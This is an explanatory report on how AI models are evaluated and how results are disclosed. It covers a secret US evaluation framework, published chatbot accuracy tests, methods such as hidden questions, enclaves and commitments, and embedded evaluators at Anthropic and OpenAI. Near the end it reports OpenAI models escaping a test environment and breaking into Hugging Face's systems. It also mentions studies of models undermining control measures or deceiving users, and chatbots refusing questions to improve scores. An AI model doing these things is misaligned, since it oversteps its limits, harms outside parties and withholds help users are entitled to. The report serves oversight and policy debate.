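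The suspension changed what "voluntary" meant, although it was not a trial of the classified benchmark, which was not due until August. A developer may still decline to take part, but it has to consider what happened to Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Soon afterwards, OpenAI was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

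### The unpublished framework

The voluntary process now had some force behind it, so its rules mattered to people outside the companies that used it. The administration finished writing them by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House official confirmed this but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it.

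On 4 August, officials went over the AI framework in Washington with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Uninvited companies did not learn what was in it. The administration had no plan to release the text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so American allies also did not know whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

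Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The White House official explained that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". With this, the official claimed a right to withhold the framework but gave no reason for doing so. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", as Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). McGuire objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

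On 7 August, in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the complete framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. It also asked which companies were participating and what legal authority the government was relying on. On 1 September it sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

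The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right called for its release in a letter first shared with Semafor.

The lawsuit soon produced 132 pages of records, but officials had blacked out nearly everything. According to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the records showed little except that two senior White House technology officials had joined the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

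Later in September, the two sides reached an agreement. But in November the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the White House offices in the lawsuit, refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some of the framework may deserve to be kept secret. It is supposed to cover cybersecurity and insider threats while the government has access to a model, and a detailed account of those defenses could help someone steal the model. It is hard to see what an attacker would gain from the rest, such as how a company asks for a decision, what happens during the 30 days, or how the government chooses trusted partners.

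### Where the process can fail

Hazard testers may miss a dangerous capability, perhaps because they stopped the model too early, or they may mistake an ordinary capability for a dangerous one. In the Fable 5 dispute, people outside the government could look for the second kind of error because Anthropic had the report and could give the same task to other models. If the concern had come from a classified benchmark, most of the company's engineers might not have been allowed to see the tasks, and Moussouris could not have read them without a clearance. A missed capability is even harder for outsiders to detect, because the model goes on sale and there is no order to dispute.

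Independent review could reduce both kinds of error. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Liu proposes bringing in outside assessors. The objection somewhat overstates the Director's control, since the Treasury and CISA share the work on the benchmark and the Director must consult other officials about each decision. But they all work for the same administration, and officials who helped choose a threshold have some reason to defend it.

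CAISI might once have provided a partly separate view from inside the government. But in November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. That gives people who might want a particular answer more contact with the people doing the tests.

Hickok expects participating companies to learn their models' scores, but an engineer without a clearance may be told only that a model has crossed a classified threshold, and so would not know which behavior to change. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide how much to tell them.

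Officials could follow the example of the NNSA's list of indicators and, for a cyber test, describe the general kinds of attack that worried them without revealing the exact tasks. But the NNSA wrote its list after a year of red-teaming, and the order allows no more than 30 days for a review. Agencies would probably have to prepare such descriptions in advance and update them as models improved.

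The Congressional Research Service identifies other weaknesses: a major developer might refuse to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Kessler's warning makes refusal less likely but does not address the other two. The Service also notes that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract hackers.

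The government still has good reasons to keep much of this secret, such as hiding the benchmark's blind spots from adversaries and keeping companies willing to share unreleased models. The earlier design did not include public reporting either. Biden's memorandum required the institute and the Energy Department to send yearly summaries of their findings to the president, and the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

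Hickok accepts that classification has a purpose but criticizes the lack of any outside check. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government on Congress's behalf. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government uses some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts and experts can later examine. The comparison is limited because publishing the benchmark's tasks could help someone cause harm, which is not true of publishing a crash test. It is a much better argument for publishing the procedure and the general reasons for a decision than for publishing the tasks.

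The lack of regular reports to Congress is even harder to justify. Members of Congress can receive classified information, and the four who wrote to Lutnick offered to discuss the Fable 5 decision at a classified meeting. A regular classified report would let members question the NSA about its errors and thresholds without revealing anything to an adversary.

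## How publishing results changes AI products

The NNSA worked privately with Anthropic, but people who test consumer products often have no arrangement with the company that makes them, so they rely on publicity. When a published result names the product, users can switch to a better one, the company can fix the fault to protect its reputation, regulators and courts can use the result as evidence, and other researchers can check whether the test was sound.

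### What each route needs

Users need published results to name each product, because an average can hide large differences. The average error rate in the voting test that NPR reported was 14%. In that October sample, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). A Claude user who saw only the average would not know that switching to ChatGPT could cut the risk of a wrong or outdated answer by about two-thirds.

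Users also need to know how the alternatives perform. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the search engines were less likely to challenge the falsehoods. Someone who heard only about the chatbots' failures might therefore have switched to a less reliable tool for these questions.

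Published test results put little pressure on a company if they don't identify whose product failed. To fix a fault, the company's engineers need the exact questions and answers, and the product's version and settings during the test. A regulator or court has to connect the fault to a particular company, product and date. It may also want the original answers, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next day.

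Outside researchers need to know the method to check a result, and published results often leave out much of it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half the cases. These are benchmark scores rather than tests of chatbots as people use them, but anyone trying to check a consumer test faces the same problem.

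All four routes work better if the tester repeats the test, because companies change their chatbots often and a single result goes out of date. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues that the public and policymakers need continuous monitoring to understand how AI affects politics and to have a say in it.

### The face-analysis audit

An early attempt to measure the effect of naming companies in an audit involved software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++. They tested the products on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more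 mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

Within seven months of the audit, all three companies had released new versions of their products. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested these versions, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, on the same photographs (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

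| Company | Named in the original audit? | Original audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the improvement for this group did not make the software less accurate overall. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.7% and Kairos's was 6.6%, both well above the named companies' rates.

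This is strong evidence that the named products improved. Microsoft also said in a blog post that it had changed its training data and testing to make its software work comparably across skin tones. The evidence that naming them caused the improvement is weaker, mainly because the original audit did not include Amazon and Kairos, so their products may have improved over the same period from an even worse start.

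The auditors did not choose the companies in the first audit at random, and five companies is a small sample. IBM's remaining error rate of 17.0% was closer to that of Kairos, which the first audit had not named, than to Microsoft's. The auditors had also sent the three companies their results before publication, so a private warning might have been enough to make some of them improve. Because the second test used the same photographs, a company could have improved its score partly by adjusting its software to that kind of picture.

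A cleaner experiment would test ten companies, warn all ten privately, publish the names of five chosen at random, and then test all ten again on new photographs. Few consumer groups would want to run it, because they would be hiding known faults from the other five companies' customers.

### The voting test and its critics

Innovating for the Public Good commissioned its 2026 test from a firm called Dewey Digital. By late October the firm had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products about every candidate in 63 close races for Congress and for governor. It took its questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions, so that they would resemble what voters ask.

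The nonprofit separated harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. In the October sample, 5.9% of answers about voting logistics could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. It also compared languages and found a gap that an overall error rate would not have shown. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of the Spanish voting questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

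The test's choice of questions is open to criticism because it included common attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races. If the test did not treat attacks on Republicans the same way, this could have affected its findings about candidates, but not its findings about registration deadlines.

Anthropic objected to a different part of the method. It told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface, which lets other software query the model directly. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web version.

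Anthropic's point is reasonable in general. In January 2024, about 50 experts, including state and local election officials, tested five AI models through developer interfaces and rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 wrongly answered that Californians could vote by text message, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. The organizers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots.

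If the 2026 web results were comparable, though, they largely answer the objection. To confirm that they were, an outsider would need to see both sets of answers and know that the testers had asked the same questions at about the same time. The nonprofit published its scores on 26 October, eight days before the election, and promised the full methodology in a final report in early November. Voters got the warning in time to use it, but other researchers had little chance to check it first.

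Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. This is better evidence than a promise to investigate, but it is still a company's account of its own product, which a second test could check. Suppose Copilot's error rate on voting questions fell from 25% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a tester would need about 7.84 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 247 answers in each round, by a standard formula. The 7.84 comes from the 80% target and the usual 5% limit on false alarms.

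Even a clear improvement might have little to do with the publicity. States United found that ChatGPT and Google AI became more accurate between the two rounds of its 2026 study, so a better score for Copilot could reflect a general trend. The tester would have to check whether Copilot improved faster than products that had not been criticized.

Earlier cases raise similar doubts. Anthropic announced a change to Claude after the January 2024 test, but it is unclear whether the test was the reason. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit that had studied chatbots and elections since 2023, says in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* that its research substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. That may well be true, but the improvement could have come from direct contact with Microsoft rather than from publication. Limited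 access to data also restricted the group's work on other chatbots, which might have provided a comparison.

### Tests of answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest recent studies of chatbots' news answers. It came from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages, using the free versions because most people do. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions.

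They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of Gemini's additional problems were with sourcing, so Google's engineers could tell what to fix first.

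The results also depended on the questions. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists flagged significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. So a tester could make the same chatbot look good or bad by choosing different questions.

The study's findings call for some caution because the broadcasters were judging how chatbots used their own journalism, and they compete with those chatbots for an audience. They also began each question by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it may have produced more sourcing errors. Neither issue makes the findings wrong, and the EBU described its method in enough detail for readers to notice both.

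The BBC had named the same four assistants in its own February 2025 study. When the EBU compared only the BBC's results from the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%. As in the face-analysis audit, the products improved after a study named them, but here there were no unnamed products for comparison. The companies were releasing better models throughout this period, so their news answers may have improved for reasons unrelated to the BBC's study.

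Readers cannot compare AI products when a tester withholds which result belongs to which product. From July 2024, for example, NewsGuard published monthly results for ten leading chatbots as a group. Because it considered the problem industry-wide, it did not say how each had performed. The group repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later, figures that The Next Web also cites.

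NewsGuard began identifying chatbots by name with its August 2025 results. Claude had repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, Perplexity in 47%, and Inflection in 57%. Earlier reports had given a group average, so readers couldn't tell the best from the worst, and the companies with the worst results had faced no more embarrassment than the others.

The share of answers that repeated the falsehood rose from 18% to 35% partly because the chatbots had become more willing to answer, so the year of anonymity does not fully explain the rise. In August 2024 they declined to answer 31% of the questions, and a year later they answered all of them. The share of answers that neither repeated the falsehood nor avoided the question therefore rose too, from 51% to 65%.

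NewsGuard's ranking is also imprecise, because NewsGuard asked each chatbot only 30 questions. Claude's 10% was three answers and Gemini's 17% was five. If the questions were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's true rate would run from about 2% to 27%, which includes Gemini's score. Inflection's interval would run from about 37% to 75%, so its result was clearly worse than Claude's. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 30 questions covered only ten false claims, each tested in three ways.

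Naming the chatbots gave readers and journalists more information, but there is little evidence yet that it changed the chatbots. The failure rate was about a quarter in the August 2026 test with NPR, compared with 35% earlier, but the NPR test covered six chatbots instead of ten and asked only about foreign propaganda, so the difference cannot be attributed to naming.

### When a public authority names the products

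Publication can also prompt officials to act. After the 2025 study, the EBU (2025) and its members urged national and European regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services, media pluralism and information integrity. The EBU and its members were also looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Regulators would still have to decide whether an inaccurate answer broke any of those laws.

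In October 2025, eight days before a parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority published its own test of voting advice from the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, which is made by the French company Mistral. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. One chatbot did so in over 80% of cases. Some smaller parties almost never came first, even when the user's views matched theirs.

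The authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to prevent it. A company may take such a warning more seriously than a nonprofit's, because the authority can investigate and fine it under data protection law. But the warning was not a ruling that any company had broken the law. The authority named AI products in a published test shortly before an election, but this does not show that the products improved as a result.

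### How publication can fail

Many users never see the results. In a poll described by the newsletter Anchor Change, only 9% of American voters said they had ever used AI to learn about politics or decide how to vote. The newsletter argues that more voters do so than realize it. People who don't know that AI wrote the summary at the top of a search page have no reason to look up a test of chatbots.

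Others may know about the errors and keep using the products. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, so most would miss an error that the source would reveal. BBC research published alongside the EBU study found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. Pressure on companies is therefore probably more promising than consumer choice, because a company that fixes a fault also protects users who never heard about it.

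Companies can also respond in ways that raise the score without improving the product much. They might correct only the answers to published questions, which is one reason testers keep some questions hidden. This is less of a problem when the published questions are the ones people ask most often. If a company corrected its answers to the most popular questions about registration deadlines, many voters would benefit even if the chatbot still got rarer questions wrong.

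Refusing to answer is an easy way to improve a score. A chatbot that refused every question about voting would make no factual errors, but it would not help anyone. Testers can discourage this by publishing the refusal rate next to the error rate, as Innovating for the Public Good did for its Spanish questions. Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on what the user gets instead, since a link to the state election office may be better than a confident answer.

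Results also go out of date, sometimes before they appear. The broadcasters collected the assistants' answers in late May and early June 2025, and the EBU published the study on 21 October. By then, any of the four assistants might have changed. Careful grading by journalists in 18 countries takes time, so testers must give up some speed for reliability. They can at least print the dates and versions next to the scores, and repeat a smaller test just before publication.

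A named result can be unfair if the method is weak, and far more people may see the product's name than the caveats. The result can also depend heavily on what counts as a bad answer. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated, more than twice the rate in the October sample. The October figure counted answers that were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, so a correct answer that left out a step might count against a chatbot in one study but not the other. A tester can reduce the risk of unfairness by sending each company its failed answers before publication and printing any objection next to the score. This gives the company time to prepare a defense, but also to fix the fault before more people rely on the answer.

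## Publishing part of a test: hidden questions, summaries, redactions and delays

Testers can disclose part of most tests and withhold the rest, at least for a time. They can publish the scores but hide the questions, publish a conclusion without its evidence, or publish everything after a delay. Sending a company its failed answers before publication is also partial disclosure, because the company learns the result before anyone else. Readers have to trust someone about whatever is withheld, so it matters who decides what to leave out and whether readers can tell that something is missing.

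### Hidden questions and public scores

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows why testers keep some questions hidden. Models must fix 500 problems in real open-source software, and anyone can look up the problems and the programmers' original fixes. According to Epoch AI's page about the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Because prior exposure raises scores and faulty checks lower them, readers could not tell whether a published score was too high or too low.

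A tester can estimate how much of a public test a model has memorized by comparing its scores on public and hidden questions. Suppose the model has memorized a share *m* of the public questions and gets a share *p* of the others right through skill. Its public score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*. If *m* is 30% and *p* is 50%, the model scores 65% on the public questions but only 50% on hidden questions of the same difficulty. The tester can then calculate the memorized share as (65 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 30%. This works only if the two sets are equally hard, so it is best to write one pool of questions and split it at random.

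NIST has long tested face-recognition software on photographs the developers have never seen, including pictures from visa applications and police bookings. Developers send in compiled programs, NIST runs them on its own computers, and it publishes the error rates under each developer's name. For a 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. In checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

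Outsiders cannot rerun that test, but they can compare named products. No developer could have adjusted its software to the test photographs. The follow-up to *Gender Shades* lacked this protection because it reused a known set of photographs.

NIST can keep its photographs private because developers send it their software to test. A large chatbot usually stays on the developer's servers, so the tester has to send the questions to the developer. A developer that logs the questions could later train on them, perhaps by accident. A contract can forbid this, but the tester may have no way to check. Each time someone tests a closed model on a hidden set, the questions therefore become a little less secret.

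MLCommons, an industry consortium, divides the prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark into two sets of about 12,000 each. Developers can practice on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other for official grading. The prompts test how chatbots respond to requests about topics such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons. The practice prompts have to resemble the official ones, or developers would prepare for the wrong test. But if the two sets are too similar, a developer can raise its official grade by training on the practice prompts, without making the chatbot safer in other situations.

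Companies also have private tests, which outsiders cannot use to compare products. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies give these tests to independent organizations, which would run them on many companies' models and share the results but not the questions. It mentions the private part of OpenAI's GDPval test as one candidate.

When a test's questions are hidden, outsiders have to trust whoever wrote them. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warn that private testers such as Scale AI have financial incentives and conflicts of interest, and that their tests can be biased even when they act in good faith. For example, if a firm sells training data to some developers and also tests their models, its questions may resemble the data it sold. Its customers would then score higher than their rivals, and outsiders could not see why.

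A tester can answer some of these doubts by publishing a few sample questions and letting an independent expert read the rest. It can also regularly replace the questions and publish the old ones. That would work well for questions about voter registration, but old questions about weapons, and especially their answers, may still be dangerous.

### Hiding the questions and the model from each other

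In a hazard test, both sides have something to protect. The tester does not want to send weapons questions to the developer's servers, and the developer does not want to hand over its model. A secure enclave could help. This is a sealed part of a computer's hardware, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read what is inside. A test in an enclave would run roughly as follows:

1. The tester and the developer agree on a program that will load the model, ask it the questions, grade the answers and release only the score. Both can read the program.
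2. The enclave loads the program. The chip then issues a statement identifying exactly which program is running, signed with a key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. Each side checks the signature and confirms that this is the program they agreed on.
4. The tester encrypts the questions and the developer encrypts the model, in such a way that only this enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

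Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and security researchers have found ways to extract secrets from some enclaves. Both sides also need to limit what the program releases, because the developer could work out many of the questions from the model's full answers.

In their January 2026 paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues say enclaves could let evaluators examine a model more deeply without exposing sensitive information. But they think such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. One inconvenience is that all parties have to be online at the same time.

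Enclaves also suit some tests better than others. A multiple-choice test needs little supervision, but a simulated attack on a network may take many attempts, and testers learn from the transcripts whether the model lacked a skill or had a broken tool. If the enclave released only the number of completed steps, testers could easily mistake a broken tool for a lack of skill.

### What a cryptographic commitment proves

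A tester can keep a set of questions secret and still prove that it did not change them after seeing the results. Before the test, it runs the file of questions and a long random number together through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code, and publishes the code. Later it can give the file and the random number to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the published code.

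Changing one comma in the file would produce a different code. With the common function SHA-256, finding two files with the same code would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any existing computer could make. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if a tester committed to the single word "pass" or "fail", anyone could calculate the codes for both words and see which one the tester had published.

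A more elaborate version lets the tester reveal one question without revealing the others. The tester gives each question its own random number and code, then combines the codes in pairs until a single code covers the whole set. Proving that a particular question was in a set of 1,000 from the start takes about ten extra codes. An auditor could then ask to see 30 questions chosen at random. If one question in ten had a wrong answer key, the auditor would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of drawing at least one.

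The matching code proves only that the file existed when the tester published the code and has not changed since. The questions may be poor, the developer may have seen them, and the tester may never have used them. A tester could also commit to ten versions of a test and later reveal only the one with the most convenient result. A public register of every commitment would expose this trick. An enclave could help show that the tester used the questions, because its signed statement can link a score to a particular program and set of questions.

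### Four levels of disclosure

Even when cryptography protects the questions, someone must still decide how much the public should learn about the results. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) discuss this choice in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, for evaluators who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They assume the company always gets the full findings, and describe four levels of public disclosure.

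| What the evaluator publishes | What the public learns | Who makes the cuts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that a review took place | The evaluator and company agree to say nothing | People may assume that nobody has looked for problems |
| A statement that a review took place | The company, the purpose and the dates | The agreement excludes all findings | People may take participation as a sign of safety |
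| A summary | The scope, main findings, limitations and recommendations | The evaluator chooses what to include, and the company may be able to redact or block it | The wording may hide how close or uncertain a result was |
| A detailed report | The methods, evidence and unanswered questions as well | The evaluator writes it, and the company may be able to redact or block it | The cuts may remove the evidence that readers most need |

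A company may insist on an exit clause, which lets it block the findings but still requires the evaluator to disclose that the review took place. The clause can persuade a reluctant company to take part, but if the results are bad, the company can block the promised report and leave the evaluator to publish only the fact of the review and its dates.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. They also describe how a summary can mislead by omission. The evaluator may feel pressure to leave out a near miss because it did no harm, even if it exposed an important weakness.

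A long report is not necessarily more informative than a short one, because evaluators can report only what they were able to see. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access in a January paper. At the lowest, evaluators can ask a model questions and read its answers but learn very little else about it. At the highest, they can inspect its internal workings, train it further and get comprehensive information from the company. Time also limits what evaluators can see. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, and UK AISI each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers might learn less from a detailed report on a few days of questions than from a summary by someone who had spent months inside the company.

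Testers also leave out details when nobody has asked them to. Reuel and colleagues looked at cases where a developer and an outside tester had both reported results. The outside testers gave only 16.6% of the basic details needed to reproduce a result, and the developers gave none. Readers can see that a paragraph has been blacked out, but they may never notice that a report omits the model's settings.

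### METR's work at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluates the most advanced AI models and has worked under several publication agreements. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it read Anthropic's full report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and assessed both its argument and the cuts made for the public version. This is useful because readers who see only the public version cannot tell whether the missing passages matter.

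Other agreements gave the companies more control over what METR published. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to block or redact their review. Anthropic did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments. The reviewers also wrote that examples Anthropic withheld from the public gave them a less favorable view of its monitoring than the public evidence did.

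By then, the two organizations had agreed on different terms for future work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team was getting access similar to that of employees. The company said it could not publish all of its safety information because some of it might help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) states that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

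Charnock and colleagues describe a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to limit such redactions. A company could remove material that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. The exception for commercially sensitive material could still cover nearly everything about how a company trains its models.

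METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

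Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, which it could have blocked, but cut a great deal from the November assessment. This is probably because METR had extensive private data for the November assessment, while Jurkovic and colleagues had based the October review on a single internal report. Deeper access can lead to better conclusions but also to a public report that includes less of the evidence for them.

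METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its own findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly what was missing, although some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers also learned some things Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

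In August, Anthropic's public version of the same report described the speed-up from AI as significant but smaller than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the central estimate in the private version was only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but many readers would have imagined a much lower figure.

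Anthropic has a serious argument for its redactions. Publishing evidence that showed other developers how to speed up their research might worsen the risk that METR was studying. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for greater openness because the science of losing control of AI is young. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and nobody can develop good safety standards from judgments whose basis is hidden.

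Cotra's argument applies particularly well to the November assessment. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Outside researchers would have been especially useful given that uncertainty. With a settled method, such as counting a model's correct answers, a trusted evaluator's word might be an adequate substitute for the data.

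A company could also show the full report to a few more people without publishing it. On 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked the company to provide a confidential, unredacted copy by 11 December to the House of Commons committee he chairs. Anthropic had already declined to share the full report, saying that public disclosure of the redacted material could help other AI developers. Byrne accepted that this might justify not publishing the material, but said it did not rule out giving it to Parliament in confidence. Anthropic's stated reason is about public disclosure, so it applies to Byrne's request only if the company doubts that the committee would keep the report confidential.

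Every additional reader is another person who might leak the secrets, and evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March, and that in May they searched its systems for weaknesses and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. This risk is one argument for having evaluators work in the company's offices on its computers, though that gives the company more control over the evaluators' notes.

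### OpenAI's agreements

In July and August 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators could publish an agreed description of the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The evaluators' report described the limits on their access, including that they could not question the model involved.

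In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of this work, and Apollo considers this permission essential to the arrangement.

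Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI can see the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. It can also refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

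Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. If that model deceived its users and the released models did not, the public report would include only the reassuring findings. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company should learn of the problem. But outsiders would know only that Transluce had examined an internal model and could not discuss the results.

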